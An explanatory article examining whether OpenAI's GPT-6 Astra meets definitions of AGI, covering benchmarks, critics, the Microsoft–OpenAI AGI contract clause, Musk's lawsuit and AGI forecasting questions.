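Astra's scores in the table come from OpenAI. According to Diario TI, the company warns that it ran its evaluations in research settings or through its developer service, and that Astra may behave differently in ChatGPT, which has other instructions and tools. OpenAI also reports that Astra finishes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the current version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Mind2Web benchmark, but the company updated the Codex harness at the same time, so part of the gain comes from the harness.

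### Why a share of tasks is not a share of the economy

The first two tests show how much a score depends on which work the designers choose. In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed fewer than 2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results would contradict each other if both measured the share of all work in the economy that GPT-5 can do.

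Suppose a town has 100 workers with equal pay, 20 of them bookkeepers, and an agent completes 73 of the 100 bookkeeping tasks in a benchmark. The agent can't do the work of the town's nurses and builders, so its share of the town's work can't be more than 73% of 20%, or just under 15%. If the 73 tasks it completes take a person 15 minutes each and the 27 it fails take three hours each, the completed tasks account for only about 18 of the 99 hours of bookkeeping, and the agent's share of the town's work is less than 4%.

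Someone also has to find the failures. If each task takes a person 30 minutes, doing 100 by hand takes 50 hours. If the agent attempts all 100 and gets 73 right, a person who needs 10 minutes to check each answer spends nearly 17 hours checking and 13.5 hours redoing the 27 failures. The firm saves about 40% of the hours, even though the agent succeeded at 73% of the tasks.

Benchmark scores can also understate how much work a model can do. Designers often choose unusually hard tasks to leave room for future models to improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools. Few jobs require answering such questions, so missing about 43% of them doesn't mean Astra would fail at 43% of the work in a job.

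Even success at real tasks may not lead to more finished products. An agent may write code much faster than a person, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. If those steps don't speed up, much of the extra code will be delayed or wasted. Under the Charter's definition, a system could therefore outperform people at programming tasks without outperforming them at producing software.

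This evidence doesn't establish that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI. The model can do many valuable tasks on a computer, often faster than its predecessor. But OpenAI hasn't shown that it outperforms the people who do such work for a living, or that these tasks make up most economically valuable work.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against a much wider range of tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that Brockman and Huang gave no definition, test or standard of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. It therefore collects tests proposed since 1950 and looks for Astra's results on each. It distinguishes direct results from earlier models' results, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test.

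The direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3 and the benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement, which cover computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works by typing commands.

For two older proposals, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society found only evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence includes GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test in 2025. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra is probably no worse at conversation than GPT-4.5, but that is an inference rather than a test result.

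Many of the remaining proposals test abilities that OpenAI's benchmarks don't measure. In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society's list also includes open-world robotics, driving and autonomous scientific discovery. None of OpenAI's results for Astra involves a robot. Without such evidence, no one can claim that a system has passed these tests, although it might be able to.

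In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which closely resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson's test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition because it counts whole jobs, including the tedious and unplanned parts that a list of tasks tends to omit.

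The society also warns against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra then helped put it into a formal language that a computer can check. If the proof holds up, it will be evidence about the internal model's ability to do original mathematics and Astra's ability to formalise and verify it.

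OpenAI could reply that its Charter uses the plural "systems", so a company's models might qualify together. That reading would be defensible, but it would make AGI a property of everything OpenAI runs, including models the public can't use. Brockman suggested that people might date AGI to "this model", and only Astra's own results can support that claim. The society concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI.

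### Goertzel, Walsh and Marcus

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra in his own work. He told Musser that it doesn't do anything he couldn't do himself, but it works faster, which lets him get more done. He still finds it lacks a creative spark. His first remark is a weaker criticism under the Charter than it sounds, because a system that could do everything a leading researcher can, only faster, would outperform humans at a great deal of work. Most paid work doesn't require the originality Goertzel is asking for.

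Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He confidently predicted that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard is stricter than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could do that and still fail at something a child finds easy. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

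Johnson's conclusion is weaker than her criticisms. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. If that is right, nobody can say that Astra falls short either, so her argument supports leaving the question open.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post looked more like marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability definition but now preferred a list of ten tasks from a bet, some of which seem to require superintelligence.

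That charge would be serious if Astra had met the earlier definition. But Huang cited no score for Astra on the ten abilities, where the pass mark is 100%. Marcus's complaint about missing evidence therefore holds under either standard, and he could have made it without the bet.

### The case for a gradual transition

Brockman's view is more persuasive as a claim about history than as a test result. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Instead, he expects most people's thresholds for AGI to be met at around the same time, whether by the previous model, Astra or the next one.

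The history of the debate partly supports him. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already thought language models were general. Grady and Huang of Sequoia waited for coding agents in January 2026, and Forrester waited for Astra. They disagree about definitions, and each new model satisfies a few more of those definitions. If AI gains abilities unevenly, as GPT-5's scores on the ten-part test suggest, there may be no particular week when it becomes generally intelligent.

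In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares Brockman's claim with the beginning of the smartphone era. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, but people can now see that it began an era. On this reading, Brockman didn't need to show that Astra had passed a test. Bauschard accepts that Astra may mark such a beginning but calls it "proto-AGI" because the public evidence doesn't show that it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

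Brockman also responds to the argument about notes and weights. He wants a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, and he considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing in a scratchpad. An employer choosing an agent would have good reason to agree. Brockman says that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected long-term work to require enormous context windows, but that writing things down has instead gone "unreasonably far".

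Brockman gives one piece of evidence that Astra depends less on its harness than earlier models did. During 2026, OpenAI's staff wrote "skills", instructions that showed its models how to do particular jobs inside the company. With Astra, some of these made the results worse, because the model found better methods than the instructions gave. Anthropic's engineers saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed the context resets they had built for Sonnet 4.5. If this continues, it will be harder to argue that an agent's ability should be credited to the engineers who wrote its harness. However, Brockman is describing his own company's product, and he gives no figures.

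A gradual change can still have a measurable crossing point. The world's population moved into cities over centuries, but demographers can estimate that the urban share passed one half in about 2007 because they had settled what to count. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" could provide a similar threshold for AGI if the company said which work it counts and published the share that its systems do better than people. Brockman's "era" has no such threshold, so no result for Astra or its successors could show that he was wrong about when it began.

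## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, contained an "AGI clause". Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology, but would lose some or all of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract therefore needed a definite point at which AGI had arrived, unlike Greg Brockman's "AGI era". After a change OpenAI made in spring 2026, Brockman could tell reporters in September that no contract depended on the term AGI.

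Microsoft and OpenAI announced some of the clause's terms, journalists reported others from investor documents and unnamed sources, and outsiders have had to infer the rest. One way to see how much the versions of the clause differ is to imagine an agent that passes every public benchmark but earns little, perhaps because customers don't trust it with real work.

### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

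Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI's announcement (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The announcement included no test for this and didn't say who would judge it. Kahn (2019) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the exact terms. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told him that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

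OpenAI later stated on its website, as quoted by VentureBeat, that the six members of the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, using roughly the definition in the Charter. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms wouldn't cover such a system. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from belonging solely to one profit-driven company.

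Microsoft could go on using OpenAI's best system under the licence until OpenAI declared AGI. An early declaration would have ended that use, but OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's money and computers, which gave it a reason not to declare AGI lightly.

The board could have declared the imaginary agent AGI, because the decision was OpenAI's alone (Fortune, 2025). The Charter refers to economically valuable work, so the agent's low earnings would have been some evidence against calling it AGI, but no published rule specified how much weight the board should give them.

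### 2023: about $100 billion in profits

When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, made the test public in December 2024 when it described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

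In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors had other caps. The threshold therefore seems to mark the point at which OpenAI could afford to pay these investors everything it might owe them. That makes sense as a financial bargain, since Microsoft would give up its special rights only when it could expect its full return.

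Accounts of this version conflict. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reports that a model would count as AGI once it generated $100 billion in profit, but the passage Willison quotes requires only the ability to generate that much. A later report by The Information, which The Decoder summarised in 2025, also says that OpenAI didn't have to earn the money first. It adds that Microsoft had to approve the method for calculating what the systems could earn.

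The reports also differ on whether the new test replaced the old one. The word "only" in the December report suggests that no system could qualify without passing the profit test. The Decoder summarised that report as saying that a system must both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the profits. The 2025 report, however, says that the companies had added a second category, "Sufficient AGI", to the original clause, and that the board could still cut off Microsoft's access by declaring ordinary AGI. A finding of Sufficient AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights. One source had told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030 regardless.

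The profit test favoured Microsoft because OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make no annual profit until 2029. The 2025 report puts the profit figure for Microsoft at $92 billion in 2023 and says it had since risen. The standard for AGI had therefore become harder to meet because of what OpenAI owed an investor, even though what people expected of a machine had not changed.

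The imaginary agent would probably fail the profit test. OpenAI could argue that the agent would earn $100 billion once customers trusted it, but Microsoft could insist on a more cautious forecasting method. If the board had kept its original power, it could have ignored the earnings and declared the agent AGI anyway. So whether the agent counted as AGI would depend on which news report was right.

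### October 2025: an expert panel

By 2025 the two companies were in open conflict over the clause. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm before a possible stock market listing and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted the clause removed. The Decoder reports that Altman suggested AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test instead. The negotiators also considered replacing AGI with superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early based on one high-performing model.

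In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder, but the contract he agreed to two months later still relied on it. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. The panel could reject a premature declaration but apparently couldn't act if OpenAI waited too long, because OpenAI still had to make the declaration first.

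The deal also reduced what Microsoft could lose by letting it keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts that share at about 20%, so OpenAI would have kept an extra $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft would have recovered part of its loss as a shareholder, since it now owned about 27% of OpenAI.

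The $100 billion threshold was based on the maximum profit investors were entitled to, and the restructuring also removed that maximum. OpenAI says all its shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The companies may have kept the number anyway, written a new definition or gone back to the one in OpenAI's Charter.

When OpenAI announced new investors on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. OpenAI (2026) introduced the statement as a reassurance that the new investments hadn't changed the partnership's terms, so "the same" may mean the same as in October. That leaves open whether the 2023 threshold had survived.

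Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. His remark evidently wasn't a declaration of AGI under the contract, because the payments to Microsoft continued.

Under these terms, OpenAI could have declared the imaginary agent AGI and sent it to the expert panel. The panel might have accepted it if it applied the Charter, but would probably have refused if it asked whether the agent could earn $100 billion. A verified declaration would have ended the entire revenue share, including the payments on ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to declare the agent AGI even if it earned little.

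### April 2026: payments regardless of progress

On 27 April the companies changed the deal again. The terms published by Microsoft (2026) don't mention AGI, but OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms, after a verified declaration | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Would end | Lasts through 2030, up to a total cap |
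| Licence to models and products | Would last through 2032 | Lasts through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights, including sale of OpenAI's developer service on its Azure cloud | Would end | Already over |
| Access to research methods | Would end (otherwise lasts through 2030) | Not in the published list |

Most observers concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Willison qualifies this conclusion with "as far as I can tell", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase about progress an "apparent reference" to the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states as fact that the clause was removed. The inference is very strong for the payments but weaker for the research methods, because the published terms do not mention those methods.

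The companies made the change for commercial reasons, not because they had agreed on what AGI is. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this might break their existing contract. OpenAI became free to use any cloud, and Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI couldn't stop, so neither company can now gain on those payments from an early or a late declaration. Microsoft would receive its share of the imaginary agent's small revenue whether or not anyone called the agent AGI.

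Brockman's remark about contracts may still have been too broad. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large Amazon investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If Amazon's contract still contained that condition in September, at least one agreement used the term AGI.

### Musk's lawsuit

In a suit filed in San Francisco in February 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor, alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). He asked the court to rule that this was so and to make a similar ruling on Q*, a secret OpenAI project that the press had reported on.

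Musk's evidence was mainly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate school entrance test, and had scored 77% on an exam for wine experts. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This falls short of the Charter's definition, which the complaint quotes. Exams test knowledge and reasoning, but they don't show that a system is highly autonomous. The complaint claims that GPT-4 surpasses people on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but the Charter requires a system to outperform them at most such work. Microsoft's researchers had also called GPT-4 incomplete. METR later put its 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes, which doesn't help Musk's case either.

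Musk had a better argument about who should decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He accepted in his complaint that the contract left this decision to OpenAI's board. But in November 2023 the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days, most of its members left, and Microsoft gained an observer seat. Musk argued that the new board would have every reason to delay a finding of AGI indefinitely, because it would end Microsoft's licence.

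Microsoft reportedly had the opposite worry, that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Both worries were reasonable, because OpenAI was judging whether a condition in its own contract had been met, and no published test limited its discretion. Outsiders could only guess whether its interests favored declaring AGI early or late.

The case that went to trial in 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, involved different claims from the 2024 complaint. That complaint had alleged breach of contract, broken promises, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, and had demanded an account of how OpenAI used its donations. The claims at trial were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's aiding of the breach. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge and jury had to decide whether Altman and Brockman's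 communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had violated it by restructuring OpenAI, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. The judge and jury could answer these questions without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they didn't rule on the merits of those claims. The jury's role was only advisory, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A verdict for Musk probably wouldn't have settled what AGI means.

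### What a contract needs from a definition

A contract can use a vague term if it says who will interpret it and what will follow. The 2019 clause let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would lose its rights if it had. But the clause had no test that both companies could use to determine when AGI had arrived, and billions of dollars came to depend on that date.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors to pass on the risk of a huge disaster. Vague terms in early bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds use conditions that are easier to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. This makes it clear when a condition has been met, but wind speed doesn't measure damage, and a storm could destroy a town while a gauge some miles away recorded only a moderate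 wind. Insurers and investors accept that mismatch because it is cheaper than years in court.

A threshold for actual profits would work in much the same way. Accounts checked by outside auditors would show whether profits over a fixed period had reached $100 billion. The test the companies chose in 2023 was somewhat less clear because it depended on a forecast of what OpenAI's systems could earn, and the two sides could disagree about the forecasting method.

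Profits, even audited ones, don't measure intelligence. Suppose two companies sell identical agents and compete on price until neither makes much money. One goes bankrupt, the other raises its prices, and its profits pass $100 billion. Under a profit test, the surviving company's agent has become AGI, although its weights, harness and notes haven't changed. The test can also miss a brilliant system if the company gives it away, because the company would never reach the threshold.

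A benchmark would measure ability more directly, but the contract would have to specify exactly what to test. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. OpenAI would also have a financial reason to train its models for whichever benchmark the contract named. Nadella's test of 10% growth would be much harder to game, but growth also depends on wars, interest rates and government policy. A system might also be generally intelligent for years before it was visible in the world economy.

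If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the October 2025 agreement limited the computing power behind the models. Computing power is easier to measure, because engineers can count operations, but it isn't a measure of intelligence either.

An expert panel could consider benchmarks, earnings and the agent's record at work together. Buyers of drug companies rely on similar outside judgment when they promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date. But the FDA existed before the contract and applies public rules to every company. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to set up a panel for a single agreement, and they never published the standard it would use. They eventually settled on fixed dates that need no panel's judgment, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the main licence.

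## Forecasting questions that need a date for AGI

Like the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, a forecasting question needs an agreed point at which AGI has arrived. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, the median forecasts in late October 2026 were 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one (about 1,900). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 from a panel of AI experts. The three dates are for different events, so differing views on how fast AI is improving explain only part of the gap between them.

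### The four tests for a weakly general system

The weaker Metaculus question dates from January 2020. In its early form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it called the same kind of system AGI. It requires a single unified software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
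- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the solver has to say what is too big;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

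The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if a developer credibly states that an existing system can do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted all of the four tests except the Atari game as met, though that count is slightly too high.

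Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, as it had fooled most of the judges in San Diego. Those conversations lasted five minutes, and whether that is long enough is open to dispute. The researchers had also told the model to play a particular character, and it did much worse without that instruction. The Loebner contest has stopped running, so nobody can award the medal.

Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original sentences and about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set given as an example in the question. Later models have very probably passed 90%.

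GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 75th percentile, and there is little doubt that current models can do school mathematics. But the question's early wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train models on much of the public web, which contains many more than ten, so a strict judge might reject almost every language model for a reason unrelated to its ability.

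The remaining test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Specialised programs have explored all its rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of practice, and they could do nothing else. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model could work out the rules, but the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player's next move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. AI companies have little to gain from trying a game from 1984, so the test may be unresolved mainly because nobody has run it properly.

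This may also explain some odd movements in the forecast. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. As January 2026 approached, the forecast moved later. It was April 2027 in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and Metaculus showed June 2028 in June 2026, although models had improved a great deal in between.

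In late October 2026, forecasters gave about a 25% chance to dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Forecasting a past date can be reasonable here, because if judges accept a system, the answer is the day someone first publicly described it and its abilities. Some forecasters may also not have updated their forecasts.

### Whether an agent is one system

The word "unified" excludes a set of specialist programs joined together to pass these four tests. The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to name the objects on the screen while it plays.

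An agent with a code-running tool, a few helper agents and a memory folder should qualify. The helpers are usually the same model with different prompts, and engineers didn't build the tools for the SAT or Atari. If the agent saves a note that the red key opens a certain door, it can read the note later and report its progress. The developer could give the same agent a tax return the next day without changing anything.

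Suppose instead that the model starts a separate program that has already mastered Montezuma's Revenge. The model might still describe the screen, but the skill would belong to the other program, and the question's author wanted to exclude such pairs. A harder case is an agent that writes its own game-playing program during its 100 hours, much as Astra wrote route-finding tools for ARC-AGI-3. The agent would have made the specialist part itself, so it would have a good claim to count as one system, though the three voters might disagree. The rule about the screen would also exclude a harness like the one for Pokémon, which gave Gemini text from the game's memory.

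This wording affects forecasts. On the betting site Manifold, one user bet "no" on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the Atari game and the unified-system rule.

### The stricter question

The standard for the "general" system is tasks that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, requires the system to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The system must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from the instructions, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject.

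That last condition may be impossible to meet with correct answers. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in the exam, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75%. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite worry. Its creator thought a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass all four tests.

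### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a system that must meet a much higher standard. It must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Unusually, the panelists had to forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

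| | Metaculus, weakly general | Metaculus, general | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Typical college-educated person | At least some humans | 90th-percentile professional |
| Range | Four tests | Four tests | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Robot needed | No | Yes | No |
| Limit on running cost | None | None | Five times human labour |
| Median date | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

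The condition in the last cell matters. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100. The experts' 2050 is the median only for the cases in which that happens, so it implies a probability of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. To reach an overall 50%, one has to go to the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the 75th percentile at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives roughly 2057. (Medians from a whole panel don't combine exactly like this, but the date is certainly later than 2050.)

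### Where the gap of twenty years comes from

Nobody has asked the same people about both definitions, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the definitions and how much from differences between the two groups. The groups' other answers allow a rough estimate.

Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI, which would be around January 2030. Only 357 people answered that question, and the middle half of their forecast runs from eight months to almost ten years. A superintelligent system would presumably outperform professionals in every office job. With some time added for a company to sell it cheaply enough and for a panel to agree that it qualifies, these forecasters would probably have dated the institute's AGI to the early or middle 2030s. On their assumptions, the stricter definition explains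 only a few years of the gap.

The institute's experts seem to think that the remaining progress to AGI will take much longer. Their median date for a model that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts expect coding ability to keep improving, but they put AGI some twenty years after that milestone. The breadth of the AGI definition may matter a great deal to their forecast.

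Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs that machines could do, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It also argues that publishing research on one type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging trends across the field.

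The choice of forecasters also matters, because the institute selects its panelists and Metaculus accepts anyone. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can shift when different people answer, even if no individual changes their mind. The institute's own two groups differ by only three years.

The survey was also several months older than the Metaculus figures. Between June and October the weak question's median moved about ten months earlier, so the survey's date might explain about a year of the difference. The panel's median experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18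 months superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

Different definitions probably explain a few years of the gap for people who expect one breakthrough to lead quickly to the next, and perhaps many more years for people who don't. Most of the rest is disagreement about the future.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried a different kind of question. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks in December 2024 and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The odds are 10 to 1, with Brundage staking $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus. That is a good bet for Brundage only if the chance of eight successes is above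 about 91%. (Both men have promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charity.)

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost (the bet's suggested figures are $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work). A task can count even if no company has attempted it, which avoids Metaculus's problem with the Atari game. The systems may be somewhat tailored to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify.

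| Task | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Unsettled |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives that go beyond the text | Probably within reach |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Doubtful because of the writing |
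| 4. Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Very good on grid games, poor on NetHack |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unsettled |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Large programs, but not reliably bug-free |
| 7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Apparently far off |
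| 8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Apparently far off |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality | Major results in mathematics; human share in dispute |
| 10. Convert mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach |

These are provisional judgments, since the panel hasn't ruled. Tasks 7 to 9 also require little or no human involvement.

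Brundage looks most likely to win on task 10. The agreed test requires correct conversions of all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof may also help with task 9, but the judges would have to decide how much of the discovery was Alpoge's and whether a theorem can count as Nobel-quality science.

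On task 6, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. The agents' port of Bun was far longer than 10,000 lines, but it had bugs, and the agents had an existing program to copy. If "bug-free" means no bugs at all, few human programmers could pass task 6 either.

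Zvi also writes that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing, which makes it less likely to complete tasks 7 and 8, and perhaps 3. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs it to complete all eight of the other tasks, including the Nobel-quality discovery and the bug-free code. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and a 99% chance that an AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030.

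A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence against AGI, because most people could never write a prize-winning book. Even a task that looks precise can leave room for argument. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer the author decided that the prediction had clearly proved wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

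### Forecasting an automated coder instead

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, mostly avoids asking when AGI will arrive. Its main milestone until recently was the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The group chose coding because researchers can measure it and because automating it would speed up AI development. On that view, the world may change quickly once coding is automated, whether or not anyone calls the system general.

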